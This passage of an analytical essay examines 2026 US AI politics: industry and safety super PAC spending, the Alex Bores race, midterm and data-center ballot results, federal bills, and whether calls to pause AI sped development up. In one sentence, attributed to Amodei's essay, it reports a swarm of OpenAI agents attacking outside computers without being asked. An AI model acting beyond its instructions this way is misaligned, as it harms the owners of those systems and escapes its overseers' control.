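Eight weeks after the 99–1 vote, a group of investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity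 also contributed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). It has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. By April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Federal filings that summer showed only $75.8 million in its three super PACs, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Some of the difference may be in an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

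A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later. It has a committee for each party and a parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which Carson runs. By November 2026, Anthropic had given the nonprofit $40 million on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Critics think Anthropic wants rules that would suit its business, a version of the regulatory-capture charge. CNBC points out that the two networks differ less than their rivalry suggests. Both want some safeguards, especially for children, and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws.

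So the spending was not a simple contest between AI companies and campaigners. By early November, committees on the industry side had spent $27.9 million on federal candidates, against $44.4 million on the other side, much of it from people who also build AI. Gage includes in the second figure two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and treat AI companies' political money as a scandal in itself. (Totals vary with the method of counting, and another tracker has $79 million for both sides together.)

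Outside Congress, a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to follow safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before it became law. Leading the Future then supported the weaker law but still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

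Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $19 million to help Bores, which made this the most expensive fight between the two sides. In June 2026 he finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had already been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, had spent $10 million to help him. In his victory speech Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

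Leading the Future could claim that it had helped keep Bores, but not his policy, out of Congress. The group's spending may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to anyone thinking of leading a push for regulation without the industry's input. Nobody has counted how many legislators it deterred from writing bills.

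The network's record in other primaries is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly backed likely winners. By July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency companies spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries but lost more often than not (Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

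After New York, the industry side became more cautious. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October only 5% of their spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that money from supporters of stricter rules was growing at around the same time. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that the two networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. The networks presumably did not expect the public to agree with them about it.

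### An accord but no law

Congress passed very little AI legislation in the summer of 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September. In the Senate, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that they had not agreed on a text and that no committee would vote before the election. Opponents also blocked a Senate bill that would have given the government early access to new models.

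Trump reached a voluntary accord with AI executives in September, the same month the heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. Companies can stop complying with a voluntary accord whenever they want, and it does not override state laws. It can also reduce pressure on Congress to act, much as the 1963 test ban reduced pressure on governments to end all nuclear testing.

In December, after the accord, a White House body called the SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. A year earlier, the same president had ordered his lawyers to find ways to attack state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues think a Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would mostly formalise what the administration already does.

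### The November elections

On the industry side, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the 3 November general election and lost all of them. It spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The conservative pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

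The table gives some of the races in which at least one side spent or took a position.

| Race | Industry side | Side wanting stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $19 million for Bores | Bores lost to another supporter of AI rules |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | — | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
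| North Carolina 1st | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout, in her primary | $0.6 million against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | Backed Jared Moskowitz | Backed Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | — | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | — | $1 million for Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost |

The $250 million in election spending described in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI with cryptocurrency. Most of it came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

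Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night and won control of Congress, so the defeats of candidates who took AI companies' money don't show that voters punished them for it. Results for candidates backed by Public First, which wants regulation, also largely followed party. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who will go to Washington two years after the veto of SB 1047, while its Republicans mostly lost. Excluding Wiener's safe seat, Gage names twelve candidates from the two networks in eleven races, and the Republican lost ten of those races.

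Other big donors also did badly, which makes it harder to say that AI money was especially unpopular. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) lists Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and two billionaires who lost their own races.

Some evidence suggests that AI mattered in its own right. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "boosters". But it does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, and members from closely divided districts might differ from the rest in several ways. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter asked directly about one issue is likely to say that it matters, and when the polling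 firm Blue Rose Research asked people earlier in the year to compare issues, AI came 29th out of 39.

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, nearly twice what AI super PACs on both sides spent in total. Many of those advertisements were mainly about electricity bills and tax breaks. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", with data centers as an example of both.

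### Data centers on the ballot

The local votes are a cleaner gauge of opinion. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centers, nearly 20 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry in 40. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures ranged from moratoria and outright bans to limits on tax breaks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter.

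Nobody on these ballots had a party label, so the Democratic wave explains less here, although it probably brought more opponents of data centers to the polls. The larger problem is that the places were not a random sample, since people generally organise a vote on data centers where someone wants to build one and the neighbours are already angry. Even so, 40 out of 41 is a remarkable record, and it fits a Gallup poll in which about 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area.

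If the demand for data center moratoria had caused a popular backlash, these are the places where it should have appeared.

### Bills after the election

None of the three serious bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan, who had put her name to the three-year override in June, sponsors one of them. Obernolte, who co-led the original version of that bill, has not formally joined the new one.

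| Date | Attempt | What the states would have lost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Enforcement of most AI laws | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Autumn 2025 | Override in the defence bill | Most AI laws | Republican leaders gave up |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Nothing directly, but it threatened lawsuits and lost funding | Trump signed it; the state laws remain |
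| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Its Democratic co-leader now has a bill without an override |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Nothing that goes further than the federal rules | Before Congress |

Some Republicans have changed their tone too. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged his party to write Trump's voluntary accord into law before the 2028 election in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026). He has no history as an AI safety campaigner. His proposal still falls well short of supporting the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer.

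The industry still wants Congress to override state AI laws. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC in July that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do", but he will have much less power over the agenda once Democrats take control in January.

### What the industry was answering

The backlash claim requires that campaigners provoked this effort. When Leading the Future launched, its two leaders said a vast force was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of state regulation. This is about the closest the record comes to a direct statement that they organised in response to people who want to slow AI. But it was also a fundraising message, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the size of the opposition.

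Kovacevich, an industry insider, gave a narrower explanation. He thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's work on state laws, and doubts that any of this would have happened otherwise. Bores's case fits his account, since the network targeted him over a particular bill, not because he had called for a halt on AI. Scalise also complained about state laws, and the industry usually argues that dozens of different rules are hard to follow and help China.

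Hardly anyone on the industry side named pause advocates as the trigger for the counter-campaign. One small campaign did mention the advocates' best-known allies. Alliance for a Better Future spent $81,000 to support Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, and its advertisement warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had sponsored the data center moratorium bill, would regulate AI "for their benefit". Simpson and colleagues had warned that opponents could use a movement's radicals in this way to discredit everyone else in it. Marshall lost, though he might have lost that election with any advertisement.

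The two sides also provoked each other. Public First formed in response to Leading the Future, and Guardrails Alliance formed partly to make taking the AI industry's money embarrassing. Within two years, safety advocates who had set out to pass a modest state law were in a spending race, which they won by a wide margin.

### What it would have done anyway

Andreessen Horowitz had already helped fund Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily on the 2024 elections to get friendlier rules for cryptocurrency. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. The cryptocurrency industry faced regulators and senators it disliked, but no movement to pause cryptocurrency on safety grounds. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares AI companies with oil and drug companies, which for decades have spent heavily whenever governments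 were about to make important decisions affecting them.

AI companies had many other reasons to spend money on politics. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and states were also writing rules on privacy, children and copyright. The industry was giving large sums for Trump's inauguration from late 2024, before either network existed, according to the Campaign Legal Center. AI companies would therefore almost certainly have lobbied, funded candidates and asked Congress to override state laws even without warnings about extinction.

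Safety campaigners probably affected the timing and targets of the industry's political spending. Without SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the industry would have had less reason to fear rules on training its largest models, and no reason to spend $8 million on one candidate in Manhattan. The campaigners may have brought the spending forward by about one election. That is countermobilization, but it accounts for much less than the full $140 million.

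### Whether it gained ground

Campaigners might have avoided some losses with a quieter approach. The fight over SB 1047, an ambitious bill, helped to organise investors who then spent two years trying to stop every other state from regulating AI. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before it became law. Trump's executive order put the Justice Department on the industry's side. Congress still has not passed a law on the most advanced models, and has spent much of its time on the fight over overriding state laws. A quieter approach could plausibly have won a light federal law by now, although Congress also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and that debate involved no warnings of extinction.

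The case that the counter-campaign failed is stronger, at least so far. In September 2024 no state had a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and by October 2026 three did. Every attempt in Congress to cancel such laws had failed. Leading the Future's main goal was a national rulebook that overrides state laws, but the bills now before Congress would give the industry new federal rules without overriding state laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Campaigners can't take credit for all of this, because data centers, electricity prices and an unpopular president were also major causes.

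Neither reading describes acceleration. The veto of SB 1047 and the weakening of the RAISE Act only kept out new limits, and the override attempts that might have removed older ones all failed. The ten-year moratorium was the most dangerous of these attempts because it would have removed rules that had nothing to do with safety campaigners. The House passed it by a single vote as part of the budget bill, so that outcome was a real possibility.

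The executive order's effect is harder to judge, because any state laws it deterred would show up only as bills that nobody introduced. The order's critics and supporters both expected it to deter states from legislating. If it stopped a law that would have passed without any fight over AI safety, then campaigners did lose ground.

Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank and says that 2028 will be the real test. Hashim and colleagues report that AI spending in that election will probably far exceed the 2026 total.

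## Whether AI development sped up after calls to slow it

The industry's counter-campaign changed few laws, but companies and governments can speed up AI development without new ones. If calls for restraint provoked them to do so, the evidence should be in the pace of AI development or in decisions that people changed because of a campaign.

### Chips and spending

Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, the year of the open letter, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had earlier estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia chips had been growing about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Growth was therefore exceptionally fast in 2023 and then fell back to roughly its old rate.

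The causes of that surge came before the letter. ChatGPT became a sensation in the last weeks of 2022. By January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI, Nvidia had already begun shipping the H100, a much faster AI chip. Epoch AI attributes the surge to the H100, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which was also released before the letter.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy a large share of the world's AI chips. The spending figures below are rounded totals from their accounts.

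| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Growth in AI computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 billion | — |
| 2023 | $150 billion | about 6-fold |
| 2024 | $230 billion | about 2.5-fold |
| 2025 | $375 billion | about 2.5-fold |

The four companies spent no more in 2023 than in 2022. They bought more AI chips by spending less on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The big increases came later, and sales explain them well. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that stretch their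 finances this far are hoping for enormous profits, which are a much stronger motive than reacting against a petition.

### The faster progress of 2026

Chips are only one ingredient of progress, and a better case for acceleration comes from the models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower is better.

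METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's models began improving faster at predicting text in February 2026. Their log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

The old rate was very slow, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from the later stages of training and from building models that reason before they answer. By this measure alone, OpenAI trained almost nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for nearly three years, far longer than the pause the 2023 letter asked for. Nobody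 credits the letter with that, and it would be just as strange to blame the October 2025 superintelligence statement for the sudden improvement four months later.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had been unable to use well. If gw is right, this is a real example of an overhang, but one caused by a technical failure inside one company, not by a pause, and some of the speed-up is OpenAI catching up with where it would have been.

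The measure also has weaknesses. OpenAI used a small set of test data from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss ignores everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward it for good answers. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR wrote in early December that two indexes of what models can do show no break in early 2026.

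Those capability measures do show faster progress, but it began earlier. METR estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length used to double about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that it has doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It found none on the fourth, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

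The other main explanation is that AI now does a good deal of AI research. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic to find out how much. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

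In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI researchers caused progress to speed up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI researchers were the cause, it would be odd for each company to have had just one speed-up, of about the same size. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

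Every explanation in this dispute is technical or commercial, which is weak evidence against the backlash claim, because a campaign might have acted through one of them, for example by convincing investors that AI was powerful enough to be worth more money. The trends could easily hide such an effect. If computing power doubles every nine months, a campaign that put the whole industry two months ahead would have given companies about 17% more of it than otherwise, which is less than the normal growth in a single quarter. Epoch AI thinks that even a lull between two generations of chips may be affecting its latest figures.

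Still, growth returned to its old rate, so the 2023 letter is unlikely to have set off a large and lasting rush to buy chips. The same figures show no sign that the letter slowed anyone down.

### What the letter's signatories did next

Elon Musk is the usual example of someone who asked others to stop and then raced to build AI himself. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched an AI company, xAI, that July. A year later, xAI opened Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI ranks it as the largest in the world at the time, and the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since.

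But Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter, and news reports in February had described him recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI. So the letter can't have given him the idea. Many critics concluded instead that he wanted a pause so he could catch up. At the launch he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well instead. The campaign's failure may have given him a convenient justification for plans he already had.

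Emad Mostaque, who ran the start-up Stability AI, also signed, and his company released new language models four weeks later. The models were much weaker than GPT-4, so releasing them was consistent with the pause he had asked for.

OpenAI didn't visibly speed up either. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which was presumably already its plan before the letter. The companies that did speed up that spring, above all Google, were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

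### Labs that began with a warning

The best evidence that talk of danger can speed up AI predates any campaign for a pause. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk, who had been giving similar warnings, that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men.

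In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI since the early 2000s, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics, but the 2015 email makes his claim about OpenAI believable.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medicine, then became convinced that the danger depended on who built it. He thought a careful company could develop safety methods that others would adopt, and show by example that caution was practical. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

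How much Anthropic's founding sped up AI depends on what its founders would have done otherwise. Amodei would probably have stayed in AI anyway, given his hopes for what it could do for medicine, and he was already in charge of research at OpenAI. But competition from Anthropic may still have sped up OpenAI. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in November 2022 partly because its staff had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic did have one, which it had held back that summer for fear of starting a race.

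If that account is right, worries about AI contributed to the surge of 2023 through the competition between two companies that might not have existed without those worries. The contribution may have been small. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and planned to release it early in 2023, so the surge would probably have come within a few months anyway.

In 2015, Yudkowsky and his colleagues mostly wanted researchers to solve the technical problem of making a powerful AI safe, and were not campaigning for restraint. They addressed people who were able to work on that problem, and some of those people decided to build a powerful AI themselves. This still happens occasionally. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which has since raised billions of dollars. A rally outside a parliament is much less likely to reach somebody who can start a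 leading lab, and since several such labs now exist, one more would make less difference.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, so Anthropic's restraint seems to have encouraged restraint at other companies for a while.

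Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies, without government help.

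Competition was behind much of this. Anthropic argued in an announcement that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

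None of these reasons is a reaction to pause campaigners, and Anthropic still thought the whole industry should adopt stricter safeguards. The change also did not obviously speed anything up at the time. Anthropic had met the requirements that had applied so far, at what it called a reasonable cost. But the change removed a constraint that might have stopped the company later.

Seven months afterwards, Amodei asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. A pause in 2023 had "made little sense back then", he wrote, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He did not credit campaigners with changing his mind. In November he still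 called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", while asking for a law that would limit the speed of AI's self-improvement. Campaigners had failed to persuade him for three years, but there is no sign that they had made him more opposed to slowing down.

### From a safety summit to an action plan

Governments changed their tone more sharply than the labs did. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the United States, China and other countries acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. When France hosted a later summit in the series in February 2025, it called the event the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, and three days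 later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Vance's line is as close as a senior official has come to blaming the safety movement, but most of his speech was about other things. He complained about Europe's rules on technology companies, promised jobs for American workers, warned about authoritarian governments, and said that large companies might want safety rules to keep out competitors. At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and compared it with Stargate, an American data center project that Trump had announced three weeks earlier. In the same week as the Stargate announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model as good as some of the best American ones. Money and rivalry can explain most of the change.

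The strongest case for a backlash in Washington concerns two donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who endorsed Trump in July 2024 partly because of the Biden administration's approach to AI. Andreessen later said he was alarmed when officials told him in meetings that spring that the government intended to control AI through a few large companies. He also objected to Biden's cryptocurrency policies and to a proposed tax on unrealised gains. Fear of AI regulation therefore helped turn two rich investors into Trump supporters, but the regulation they feared came from the government, not from people asking for a pause. Trump would very probably have won without their support.

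On his first day in office Trump repealed Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had made the developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform had promised this, saying that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The order didn't limit training, and Biden might never have issued it without that year's alarm about AI. Its repeal therefore mostly put developers back where they would have been if nobody had campaigned.

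The AI Action Plan of July 2025 could have a larger effect on speed, because it called for faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants. It discussed global dominance, competition with China and bureaucracy that slows companies down. It also directed agencies to test advanced models for national security risks and to fund research into how models work, which would be unlikely if the plan were a backlash against safety. The push to build also predated the plan. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers.

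The closest thing to a direct test came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading labs asked for a slower pace and the president responded within weeks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the resulting accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to independent audits, while Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local objections.

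Trump had already taken this position before the call for restraint, although it sounds like acceleration in response. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, according to Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. By the start of that month, Trump had written that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", TechRadar reported in *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. He was reacting to local campaigns against data centers, and this was only a remark. The same article reported that many states had made data centers harder to approve and that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had turned against the data centers he once promoted.

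### China's reasons

If Western pause campaigns had encouraged China to race, Chinese policy would probably have changed after 2023. The government had already set its goal in 2017, when it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. After the pause letter, it signed the 2023 summit declaration and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In its major plans, the government justifies AI by economic growth, national security and self-reliance, and doesn't present Western hesitation as an opportunity.

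The American ban on exporting advanced chips, which began in October 2022, did change Chinese policy. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up its third and largest fund for the domestic chip industry, worth about $47 billion. Beijing had wanted independence in chips for years, but the ban made that goal far more urgent. Some pause advocates want export controls as part of a moratorium, and these would probably provoke a similar response. However, the ban also slowed Chinese developers by leaving them short of chips.

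American officials mention China much more often than Chinese officials mention pause campaigns. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), even though the two governments had just agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Where refused data centers went

Local bans on data centers could speed AI up only indirectly, by pushing developers towards places with quicker permits or cheaper electricity. So far they seem mainly to cause delay. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. According to a September 2026 TechRadar headline, opposition cost technology firms $130 billion in three months.

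Totals like these overstate the computing power lost. A developer often applies in several places to build one data center, so after a refusal it may lose only one of its applications. The value of a large project also covers spending planned over many years.

After local opposition, some data center projects moved only a short distance or stayed where they were. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more of its data centers. The company might have expanded there anyway. In Arizona, the Tucson city council voted in August 2025 not to annex the site of a planned data center, which would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and changed the design to use much less water.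 This gave Tucson's residents something they wanted but did little to slow AI.

The clearest displacement of data center construction happened in Asia, before the current campaigns. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Developers moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. Data center capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 by 2024, counting sites still in planning or under construction, which is nearly as much as Singapore has in total. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, so some of this growth would have come without the ban, and the AI boom added to it. Even so, a restriction in one small country may have increased total construction across the region.

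Developers in Singapore had no other county to move to. An American developer that one county turns away can usually find a willing one nearby with similar power and permits, so the refusal delays the project by some months and does not speed it up.
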